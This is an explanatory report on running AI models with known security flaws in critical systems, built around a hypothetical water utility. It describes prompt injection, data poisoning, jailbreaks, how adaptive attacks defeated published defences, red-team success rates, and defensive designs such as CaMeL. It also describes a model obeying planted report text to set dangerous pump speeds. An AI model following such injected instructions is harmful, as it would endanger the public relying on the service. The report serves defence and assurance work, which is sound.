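# Using AI models with known security flaws in critical systems under certification and standards

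## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Machine-learning models, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition, have security flaws that their makers know about and cannot fully remove. An attacker can make a model give wrong answers by preparing the right input or tampering with the data it learns from. Companies and public bodies want to use such models in power grids, water plants, hospitals, aircraft and vehicles, where a wrong answer can hurt people. Engineers in those sectors have long used standards and certification to handle imperfect components. They settle how much risk may remain, and an assessor checks that the product stays below that level. Whether the same approach can work for AI models is an open question.

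A hypothetical water utility receives written inspection reports from contractors at its pumping stations. The reports might mention an overheating bearing or a stretch of main that needs lower pressure until Thursday. A language model, which is a model trained on large amounts of text to produce text, reads the reports and proposes pump settings. One day a report includes a sentence meant for the model, telling it to propose full speed at one station overnight. If the model follows that instruction, the proposed speed could burst a main. A different sentence could slow the pumps until a hospital loses water pressure. The utility knows about this weakness because its own testers exploited it before launch. May it still use the model? If so, what safeguards must there be between the model and the pumps, and who should check them?

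### Risk, safety and approval

The utility's model serves a critical application, meaning one whose failure can kill or injure people or interrupt an essential service. The phrase "high-risk AI", common in policy writing, often has a different meaning. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) uses it for systems that influence socially sensitive decisions, such as who gets housing, credit or a job.

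The planted sentence works because of a known flaw, meaning a way of making a model misbehave that its developer or operator knows about and has not removed. The developer is the organisation that builds or adapts the model, and the operator is the organisation that uses it, here the utility. Residual risk is the risk that remains once all the chosen safeguards are in place. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk by how far an event threatens something and how severe the outcome would be. It does not recommend a tolerable level of risk because that depends too much on the application, so somebody else has to decide how much residual risk is acceptable for a town's water supply.

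Safety is freedom from physical harm, and security is resistance to an attacker. If the model misreads a badly scanned report and proposes too much pressure, the utility has only a safety problem. A thief who uses the model to copy customer records creates only a security problem. The planted sentence creates both problems, which makes it awkward for specialists in either field. Safety engineers are used to parts that fail at a measurable rate, but an attacker who finds a sentence that works will send it again and choose the time when it does the most harm.

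A standard is a published set of requirements or recommended practices. Certification is an outside body's written statement that a product or organisation meets a standard, so it covers only what the standard covers. Conformity assessment is a wider term that includes makers' checks on their own products. Assurance is the evidence and argument for believing that a particular system is acceptably safe and secure in a particular use. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it happens. The utility could buy a certified model, lack good grounds for trusting it with pumps, and still have to compensate people whose basements flooded.

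### How attackers make a model misbehave

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately made a small change to so that a model gives a wrong output. The change can be too small for a person to notice. Vassilev and colleagues recount well-known cases in which altered images caused classifiers to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs and autonomous vehicles to swerve into the oncoming lane.

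Data poisoning corrupts the training data so that the trained model misbehaves, sometimes only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The attacker may need only a small amount of poisoned data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes experiments in which 250 poisoned documents compromised models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, even though the larger model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data.

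The attack in the contractor's report is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that a language model reads, and the model follows that text as an instruction. The attacker does not need access to the model, only a way to add text to what it reads.

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get a model past its developer's restrictions. The attacker is the user, who at the utility might be a disgruntled employee or someone with a stolen password.

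Prompt injection is the obvious worry for the pumps, since the model's job is to read text written by strangers. If the developer tunes the model on a decade of old contractor reports, an attacker could also poison that training data, and if contractors attach photographs of gauges, an attacker could alter the images. Defences exist against each of these attacks, but testers keep getting past them.

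### Ordinary software also runs with known flaws

Security flaws in the utility's software would not be unusual on their own, since nearly all software has them. They are publicly recorded on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, where each flaw has its own number. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reported in mid-November that the year's new entries had passed 100,000, more than double the total for all of 2025. The figures come from the US security firm VulnCheck, which credits AI-assisted research with most of the discoveries.

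Attackers have exploited only about 1.4 percent of these flaws, or 1,363 so far in 2026, according to VulnCheck. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that this share has held steady while the total has climbed. Counts vary widely by source. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's analysts found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. On either count, a security team that treated every listed flaw as an emergency would spend most of its time on flaws that nobody attacks.

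In June CISA (2026), the US federal cybersecurity agency, ordered other agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and defer action on lower-risk ones. The deadline depends on whether the affected system faces the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack gives them. *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026) lists the deadlines as three days, 14 days, 60 days and the next system upgrade. The last tier sets a precedent because it means a government agency may knowingly run flawed software, with official approval, until the next upgrade. The order binds only federal civilian agencies, but according to the defence-electronics association AFCEA, CISA "strongly encouraged" the owners of critical infrastructure to adopt it as well.

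The precedent is real, but it is less reassuring than the 1.4 percent figure suggests. OpenEMR is a free health-records program that its makers estimate 100,000 medical providers use. In November 2026, more than 100 of its flaws were added to the CVE list. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers were exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours of their getting CVE numbers, and that decoy copies VulnCheck had put online in seven countries recorded more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days. As of early December, none of the OpenEMR flaws appeared in CISA's own catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which is one factor in its deadlines. So this kind of triage can misjudge a flaw in a critical sector, and the time to correct the mistake is shrinking. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck's median time between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation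 fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

### Why a model is harder to repair

A programmer can usually fix an ordinary flaw by finding the lines of code at fault, rewriting them and sending out a patch. A model has no such lines because its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. The tendency to follow a planted sentence is spread through these weights and mixed with the general ability to follow instructions, which the utility is paying for.

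Musser and colleagues examined the consequences after a July 2022 workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials. Repairing a model may require expensive retraining, which may make it perform worse on inputs that are not attacks, and sometimes repair is not feasible. A model's flaws depend on its training data in ways that are hard to predict before training ends, and testers cannot try every input a user might send. Flaws can also appear or disappear when the developer updates the model, so an attack or remedy that works on one version may not work on the next. Musser and colleagues therefore expected organisations to be more likely to leave systems with known flaws online and to put relatively more effort into limiting the damage, which is roughly the water utility's situation.

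An agency that puts off a software patch until the next upgrade can say when the flaw should go away, but the utility cannot. Its model's weakness is more like the brittleness of cast-iron pipe, which engineers have to design around for as long as the pipe is in the ground. The comparison with ordinary software therefore supports the conclusion that running a system with known flaws is normal and can be responsible, but not that the usual method of ranking flaws and patching the worst first will work on a model.

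### Whether a model's weakness counts as a vulnerability

Security specialists disagree about whether such a property is a "vulnerability". The disagreement has practical consequences. Operators look for flaws by CVE number, so they can easily miss a weakness that doesn't have one, and there is no number to attach a repair deadline to.

The chip-maker NVIDIA takes the narrow view. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two tests for a CVE entry. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and the problem must be specific to that model, so that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA argues that models almost never meet either test. In its view, a model that misreads a doctored image is applying its weights as trained, and because every model is open to this kind of attack, an entry would only repeat what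 everyone knows. NVIDIA blames the application that let the hostile input through, just as a badly written website is to blame when an attacker slips commands into its database. It allows one possible exception, for a model that somebody has deliberately poisoned, because people can track a particular file of poisoned weights.

Red Hat, which supplies open-source software and some AI models to businesses, defines a vulnerability differently. It counts any weakness in an AI system that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component, and it grades these flaws from Low to Critical. It excludes unexpected behaviour that harms none of those properties and falls outside the model's documented purpose, mainly the production of harmful content. Red Hat calls this excluded category "AI safety", but a safety engineer at a water plant would mean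 something very different by "safety".

Red Hat's severity grades suit a shared server better than a pumping station. Red Hat grades an attack Critical if it is easy and lets a stranger read or delete other users' data without those users doing anything. It gives its lowest grade, Low, to poisoning that leads a model to produce wrong or malicious data, although at the utility wrong data means a wrong pump setting. So even when a model's weakness does count as a vulnerability, its severity grade may indicate little about physical danger.

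The CVE Program, which runs the list, has rules that partly support both positions. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), numbering authorities may not decide a case solely on the ground that the product is AI, and they should assign a number whether or not a fix exists. Both points favour Red Hat's reading. A product that someone has altered to contain a backdoor may count, which matches NVIDIA's exception. But the ability to get past an inherently imperfect detection technique normally does not count, and that could exclude many ways of getting a planted sentence past a filter. It is unclear how well the list captures AI flaws in practice. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sets out to investigate this by classifying the entries from 2021 to 2025.

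There is more agreement about the utility's flaw than the dispute suggests. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record its AI working group's view that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. The entry on prompt injection in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software weakness, likewise points to applications that give a model trusted and untrusted text without distinguishing between them. The utility's software does this when it puts a contractor's report next to the utility's own instructions.

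NVIDIA's comparison with databases has a weakness. A programmer can send a database its command and the user's text separately, so the text cannot act as a command. A language model receives both as one run of text, and no equally clean separation is available. The CVE Program's rules cover cases where one product is vulnerable because it uses another. Each faulty implementation gets its own number if there is a secure way to use the other product; otherwise, a single number covers them all. Whether the flaw belongs to the utility's software or to language models in general therefore depends on whether anyone can build a secure application around a model that will sometimes follow instructions in untrusted text.

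## Which flaws remain, and how attack testing measures them

### Why prompt injection may be permanent

It may never be possible to stop prompt injection completely. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued this in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He was addressing security engineers who mistake prompt injection for an old problem with a new name.

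The old problem in NVIDIA's comparison is SQL injection, a database attack named after the language programs use to send commands to databases. Programmers can fully prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the text a visitor enters.

A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from the text so far. The usual remedies include detecting attacks, marking which text is data, and training the model to give priority to its instructions. David C objects that all of them try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. Blocking known phrases is especially weak, since an attacker can reword them in endless ways.

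David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its special powers on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable". The organisation should therefore make attacks less likely to succeed and less harmful when they do, mainly through safeguards outside the model, and accept that some risk will remain. David C writes that a system whose security cannot tolerate that risk may not be a good use for a language model, a possibility that a water utility has to take seriously.

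The argument is sound in that a model without a built-in separation can't offer the kind of guarantee a parameterised query gives, but it doesn't show that no training could ever be enough. Models learn many distinctions that nobody built in, such as the one between French and Spanish, and they rarely get that one wrong. However, many people have a reason to look for a report that a model will mistake for an order, while nobody has a similar reason to look for a French sentence that it will mistake for Spanish. David C mostly hedges ("may never", "a good chance"), but at one point writes that the risk "can't be mitigated", which reasoning about tokens cannot show. Experiments are needed to find out how reliable a learned distinction becomes when someone is looking for the exceptions.

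### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, some designed to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks. They argued that developers usually test their defences against a fixed collection of old attacks, or against generic attack software with a small computing budget. A real attacker studies the defence first. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack.

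Most of the team's attacks followed the same cycle. The attacker proposed candidate texts, scored how close each came to the goal, and used the promising ones to propose better ones. In one version, a second language model wrote the candidates and used their scores to improve them. Another generated new texts from the most successful earlier ones, and a third used the target's internal workings to calculate which changes would help. The team also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked by hand. The team allowed itself plenty of computing power because it wanted to know whether the defences worked, not how much computing power it took to break them.

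Most of the 12 defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero, and MetaSecAlign's was 2%. The team reproduced such results with the old attacks, which succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but the adapted attacks succeeded far more often.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Marks the trusted text; repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
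| RPO | Adds a protective prompt tuned by computer | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Screens text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
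| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knows the design |

These figures do not rank the defences, because the team tested each one using its inventor's own procedure, and those procedures differ. The tests also deliberately favoured the attacker. For example, the automated attacker could see a detector's confidence score, which a contractor filing a report could not. But the human attackers often had limited information, and they still succeeded in every case the team evaluated. In the subset of scenarios where the team compared the two directly, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the humans, as a group, succeeded in all of them.

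The detectors' failure is the most relevant to the pumps. Many of the texts that got past them looked like routine office policy, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of honest text. Contractors' reports contain many legitimate requests to change how the pumps run, and a hostile request for full speed overnight looks much like an honest one for low pressure until Thursday. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in detectors, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers, but stacking several of them did not solve the problem.

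### How to run a red-team test

A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf. The main result is usually an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal under stated conditions, which matter as much as the rate itself.

The first is the threat model, which defines who the attacker is, what they want and what they can access. At the utility, the attacker might be a contractor with a login, or a stranger who has broken into a contractor's email. They might want the AI model to propose running one station's pumps at full speed. A careful threat model would also include a contractor who lies about a bearing. The AI model might then respond sensibly to a false report, and no defence against prompt injection would help.

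Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker access: seeing everything inside the model, seeing its outputs and its numerical confidence in them, and seeing only the outputs. A contractor might not see even the outputs, only whether the pumps speed up. But if the utility's model is a commercial one, anyone can buy access to it and practise attacks on it outside the utility.

Testers must also decide whether to attack the bare model or the model with its filters and other safeguards switched on. For a September 2026 system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 in the form the public uses, in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers some blocked requests. Results from such a test apply to the whole system and may not hold for a customer with a different setup.

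Scoring attack tests is often difficult. Many tests use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, but attackers can fool the judge too, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand. The utility doesn't need a model as judge, because a proposed pump speed is a number that a few lines of code can compare with a limit. Its testers still have to choose whether to count every unsafe proposal as a success or only those that would have reached a pump.

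Finally, the reported success rate depends on how testers count attempts. They can report the share of all attempts that succeed, or the share of scenarios (separate test tasks) in which at least one attempt succeeds. The same test can produce a tiny figure by the first method and an alarming one by the second.

### Success rates in 2026

The largest body of public evidence comes from competitions run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on one in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers gave the full data to the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards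 and Innovation. The competition now recurs, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 in which attackers tried to make models leak private data, destroy files or send money.

The two institutes, Gray Swan and several developers also built a fixed test, called IPI, out of such attacks. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported results for 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% with 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Muse Spark, 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for the weakest GPT-5.6 variant, Luna. Anthropic was testing its competitors' models, but the conditions did not obviously favour its own, which ran without extra safeguards while the others may have had some.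 Anthropic later described Fable 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the same test.

Anthropic also ran attacks that adjust to their target. In coding tasks, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. A filter that inspects incoming text cut this to 0.18% of attempts and four scenarios. The company points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact system they face and risk detection with every attempt.

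Claude Mythos 5's results show how much the setting matters. Without safeguards, 0.45% of attack attempts succeeded in the coding test and 29.7% in a browser test. The attackers and the number of attempts also differed, so the task alone doesn't explain the gap, but a customer who had seen only the coding figure would have badly underestimated the browser figure. None of these tests involves pump settings. The utility can use them to choose between models, but it has to run its own test to learn how often attacks would succeed on its system.

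Comparisons over time can also mislead. In late 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser extension succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 without safeguards, and 1.4% with improved safeguards. In the July 2026 browser test, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against the newer Opus 4.8, also without safeguards. Anthropic had switched to a different set of attacks, written by professional red-teamers, so the higher rate does not show that the newer model was more vulnerable. A maximum attack success rate in a standard would mean little unless the standard also specified the attacks.

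Some developers publish far less. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in spring 2026 and found that OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5, against known attacks in one setting, while Google published no prompt-injection figures for Gemini 3. A utility comparing suppliers would have had little data to use.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chance of success in another. The probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 300 attempts, that chance rises to about 95%. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

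Real attempts are not independent, and published figures show how far they are from it. The table below uses Anthropic's results, Gray Swan's test of Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and figures for Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. The fourth column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

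| Model | Success with one attempt | Attempts allowed | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

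The measured figure is lower every time, probably mainly because successes cluster. Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5 is an extreme case. The attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate was therefore about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13. If successes had been independent and equally likely in every scenario, the attacker would have broken about nine of the 14.

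This is good news for the average customer but not much use to the water utility. The average rate of 0.54% describes neither the 13 scenarios nor the other one, and the utility does not know which of these its single task resembles.

Attempts can also be less varied than they look. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research into this problem, where thousands of successful attacks may be repeats of a single one. If the utility's testers send 1,000 rewordings of the same trick and all of them fail, they have learned only how the system handles that trick.

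The formula errs in the other direction when an attacker learns from failures, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed. The attacker may also learn by practising elsewhere. Dziemian and colleagues found general strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so practice on one model can help an attacker against another. But they also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, a Chinese model, and on none of the commercial closed models. If the attacker can practise on the same model the utility uses, the utility may see only the final, polished attempt.

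The utility has some control over n. A contractor who can file one report a week needs almost two years to make 100 attempts, and a supervisor who reads the rejected proposals should notice something odd long before then. If the reports come in through an open web form, an attacker can make 100 attempts in an afternoon. David C recommends watching for failed attempts because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack before it works.

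### How far training has come

The figures also help answer the question that David C's argument left open. The three training-based defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had all trained models to resist a set of attacks generated in advance. Work on image recognition had already shown that this fails against new attacks. Searching for new attacks throughout training did give image models meaningful robustness, but only against the kinds of attack included in the search. The failure of StruQ and MetaSecAlign is therefore weak evidence against training in general.

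Developers have since tried the better method on language models. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model that it trained to attack its other models, with as much computing power as some of its largest projects of that type. OpenAI used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed a sixth as often on the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection. In Anthropic's results on the IPI test, however, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, barely less than the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Unlike OpenAI's test, IPI hides its instructions in material that the model reads while working, as at the utility. Robustness against one kind of injection does not seem to guarantee robustness against another.

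Anthropic's own models show clearer progress. In the computer-use test with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 7.14% for Opus 4.8 to 0.54% for Opus 5. The coding test showed a similar drop, although part of it may come from the attacker having practised on earlier models. However, Zorz reports that agents became easier to hijack when researchers trained them on more injection attacks.

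So training can cut the success rate of attacks by a factor of ten or more from one model to the next, which is more than a reader of the 2025 experiments might have expected. But no developer has trained a model that resists every attack. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The company also seems to work on that assumption. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an ongoing search for new attacks on its web-browsing agent, so that it can patch them before criminals use them.

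### Images and poisoned training data

Red teams test image models by limiting how much an attacker may change a picture, having a program search for the most damaging change within that limit, and counting how many pictures the model then gets wrong. Nasr and colleagues note that simple programs that need little computation find these changes far better than any person could, whereas people still beat programs at attacking language models. An automated test is therefore more informative for an image model than for a language model. Variations on simple, known attacks regularly broke defences that researchers had presented at leading conferences.

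If the utility's model also reads photographs of pressure gauges, its testers could use such a program to look for small changes to the image that turn a reading of 4 bar into 9. They would have to choose the limit on the size of these changes carefully, because an attacker doesn't have to stay within it. Someone with access to the gauge can put a sticker on it or photograph a different one.

Data poisoning is harder to test for because a poisoned model may behave normally until its input contains the trigger. A red team that doesn't know the trigger phrase could send a million ordinary reports and see nothing wrong. Researchers instead plant the bad documents themselves, train a model on them, and measure how often the trigger works. The 2025 experiments arrived at their figure of 250 documents this way. Such a test measures how few poisoned documents are enough, but a developer can't use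 it to find out whether somebody has already poisoned the model it is about to sell. According to Nasr and colleagues, later and better attacks have defeated most defences against poisoning and hidden triggers, as they have the other defences.

Checking the training data by hand can easily miss poisoned reports. Suppose the developer tunes the utility's model on 100,000 old reports and an attacker has planted 250 poisoned ones among them. By the same formula as before, an inspector who reads 200 reports picked at random has about a 39% chance of seeing even one poisoned report, and would still have to recognise it. The 250 figure comes from training models from scratch, so the number needed to corrupt a finished model could be quite different.

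### What a test that finds nothing can show

In Opus 5's browser test, with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, red-teamers' attacks never succeeded in ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. The Decoder's headline suggested that Anthropic might have solved the problem.

A cautionary example followed about a month later. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with the same type of safeguard. Anthropic had hired an outside firm, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for that system, which worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. He arranged a website and some files so that the model's own reasonable attempts to finish a harmless task led it to run his code, and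 he never told it to do anything harmful. The firm's result may well have been accurate for its 72 scenarios, which did not include Rehberger's attack.

When one sentence fails to fool a model, that is little evidence that the next one will fail too. A water main that holds at 15 bar will also hold at 10, because the stress on the metal rises steadily with the pressure, so one test covers all the lower pressures. Sentences have no such order, so a tester can't try the "hardest" one first and infer that the model will resist the rest. Statistical methods can turn a run of failed attacks into an upper limit on the success rate, but only for attacks drawn from the same source as those in the test, and a real attacker can use any source. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most a test can do for a defence is "*fail to prove that the defense is broken*".

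When a test finds no successful attacks, that may also reflect a weak attacker more than a secure model. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes two automated attackers that learn from their successes. Against leading models they had none, so they never improved, even though people and stronger programs were breaking such models at the time. In November 2026 the security firm PromptArmor announced with *FrontierBreach* that it had successfully attacked leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says no other known test had broken. The firm has an interest in such results, but a single working attack is enough to show that a model can be broken.

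A lack of real-world attacks does not remove the need for testing. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes widely used lists of software risks, kept prompt injection at the top of its list for language-model applications in 2026, although there had been few incidents (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). The low number could mean that attacks are harder outside the laboratory, or that few people have yet had a good enough reason to try. Some people would have such a reason if a model influenced a town's water pressure.

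If the utility's red team spends two weeks sending hostile reports and none works, the utility will know that those reports failed against that version of the model with those safeguards. It can rule out the easy attacks and roughly estimate how much effort it would take to find a harder one. It still has to plan for when somebody puts in that effort and finds one.

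## Building a system that stays safe when its model is fooled

The utility's engineers can prepare for a successful attack by assuming that an attacker already controls everything the model writes, then working out what that attacker could do to the pumps. NCC Group, a security firm that attacks AI systems for its clients, recommends this approach in *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*. It says developers should treat any model that reads text an attacker could have written as the attacker's agent. Safety then depends on what surrounds the model, which is also where David C wanted organisations to put their main safeguards.

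NCC Group would trust a model only as much as the least trusted person whose text it has read. If a contractor can't change a pump's speed, a model that has read the contractor's report shouldn't be able to either. The same limit applies to a second model that reads only the first model's summary, because the summary may repeat a sentence that an attacker planted in the report.

A companion article, NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures*, goes further and argues that nobody can securely expose a model to untrusted data and also trust its output. Taken literally, that seems to rule out the utility's project, since the pump settings have to come from contractors' reports. The utility can address this by treating each proposal as a request from the contractor who wrote the report. It already knows how to handle requests from contractors, some of whom are careless or mistaken. The new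 danger is that the request arrives on a tidy form from the utility's own software, which makes it look more official than it is.

### The safeguards around the model

Least privilege means giving each component only the access its job requires. The utility's model has to read reports and file proposals, but it doesn't need customer records, an email account, a connection to the pump controllers or permission to edit its own limits. NCC Group also advises developers to keep a detail away from the model if ordinary software can supply it. The contractor's login already shows which station the report is about, so the software can fill in the station number. A hostile report about station 4 then can't change anything at station 9.

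A deterministic safeguard is a fixed rule or device outside the model that limits what its output can cause. At the utility, a few lines of code could reject any proposal that exceeds a maximum pressure, falls below a minimum or changes a pump's speed too quickly. This code receives only the numbers, so the wording of the report has no effect on it.

An independent shutdown system has its own sensor and wiring and works even when the control system has failed. A pressure switch could cut power to the pumps at a set pressure, and a relief valve could let water out of the main. These devices protect against a burst pipe, but stopping the pumps would help an attacker who wants to cut off the hospital's water. The utility needs a different device for that attack, such as a standby pump that starts by itself when pressure at the hospital drops.

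A run-time monitor checks the system while it operates and switches to a simpler method if something looks wrong. The utility can easily fall back on the fixed daily schedule it used before it had the model. A car on a motorway has no such easy option, because stopping in its lane may be as dangerous as driving on. NCC Group gives the example of an oil-processing plant where a model monitors the sensors for signs of danger. If the model misses a sign, other mechanisms must still be able to shut down the process.

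The last safeguard is a person who approves each action before it takes effect, using a button that the model can't press.

### Six design patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent (a model that can take actions through software tools) has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on today's language models can meet this standard, so they describe six patterns that each restrict what the agent can do.

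| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Get the wrong action picked, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads untrusted text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document |
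| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads the untrusted text and has no tools | Falsify what the reading model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program, which then runs on the untrusted text | Change the values the program works with |
| Context-minimisation | Software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the action taken before the deletion |

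Map-reduce suits the utility well. A separate copy of the model reads each report and fills in a form that accepts only numbers and dates, and ordinary code combines the forms. A hostile report can then corrupt only its own form.

The action-selector pattern is stricter. The model would choose from, say, five pump schedules that the engineers have already tested. It couldn't handle an unusual request, and a hostile report could still cause it to choose a schedule on the wrong day, but nobody could use it to run the pumps on an untested schedule. The utility should check whether five schedules would be enough before building anything more elaborate.

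### How CaMeL works

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025. It combines the dual-LLM pattern, proposed by the programmer Simon Willison, with code-then-execute and adds a way of tracking where each piece of data came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. If the utility used it, a request from the duty engineer for the day's proposals would go through these steps:

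1. A privileged model reads the engineer's request and a description of the available tools, but none of the reports. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Whenever the program needs something from a report, the interpreter calls a quarantined model, which has no tools.
3. The quarantined model reads the report and returns the requested item, such as a pressure or an end date. The interpreter stores it as a variable, and the privileged model never sees it.
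4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people allowed to read it. Anything computed from that value keeps track of where it came from.
5. Before the program uses a tool, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the proposed action and its tags and either allows or refuses it.

The main guarantee is control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* to mean that the agent can take only the steps in a plan fixed by trusted information. A report may affect which of the plan's existing branches the program follows, but it can't add a branch. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such designs, describes the remaining danger: an injection "can only make an answer wrong". The guarantee holds however cleverly an attacker words the report, because it depends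 on the interpreter and not on the model's judgement. The filters and training methods that Nasr and colleagues broke offered no comparable guarantee.

For the pumps, though, a wrong answer is most of the danger. If a planted sentence makes the quarantined model return 9 bar when the correct figure is 4, the program still runs as planned and proposes 9 bar. The tags help a little, because a policy could refuse to change station 9 based on a report from a contractor assigned to station 4. But a policy that refused every pressure taken from a contractor's text would also block all the legitimate proposals. CaMeL would therefore be good at keeping a hostile report away from the utility's email and customer records, but much worse at protecting the pumps.

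### What CaMeL costs

The privileged model has to write its program before it knows what the tools will return. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected reference to "the same valve as last time" can look up the valve, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the exact format of every tool's output to the tool descriptions so that the privileged model could write code for data it had not seen.

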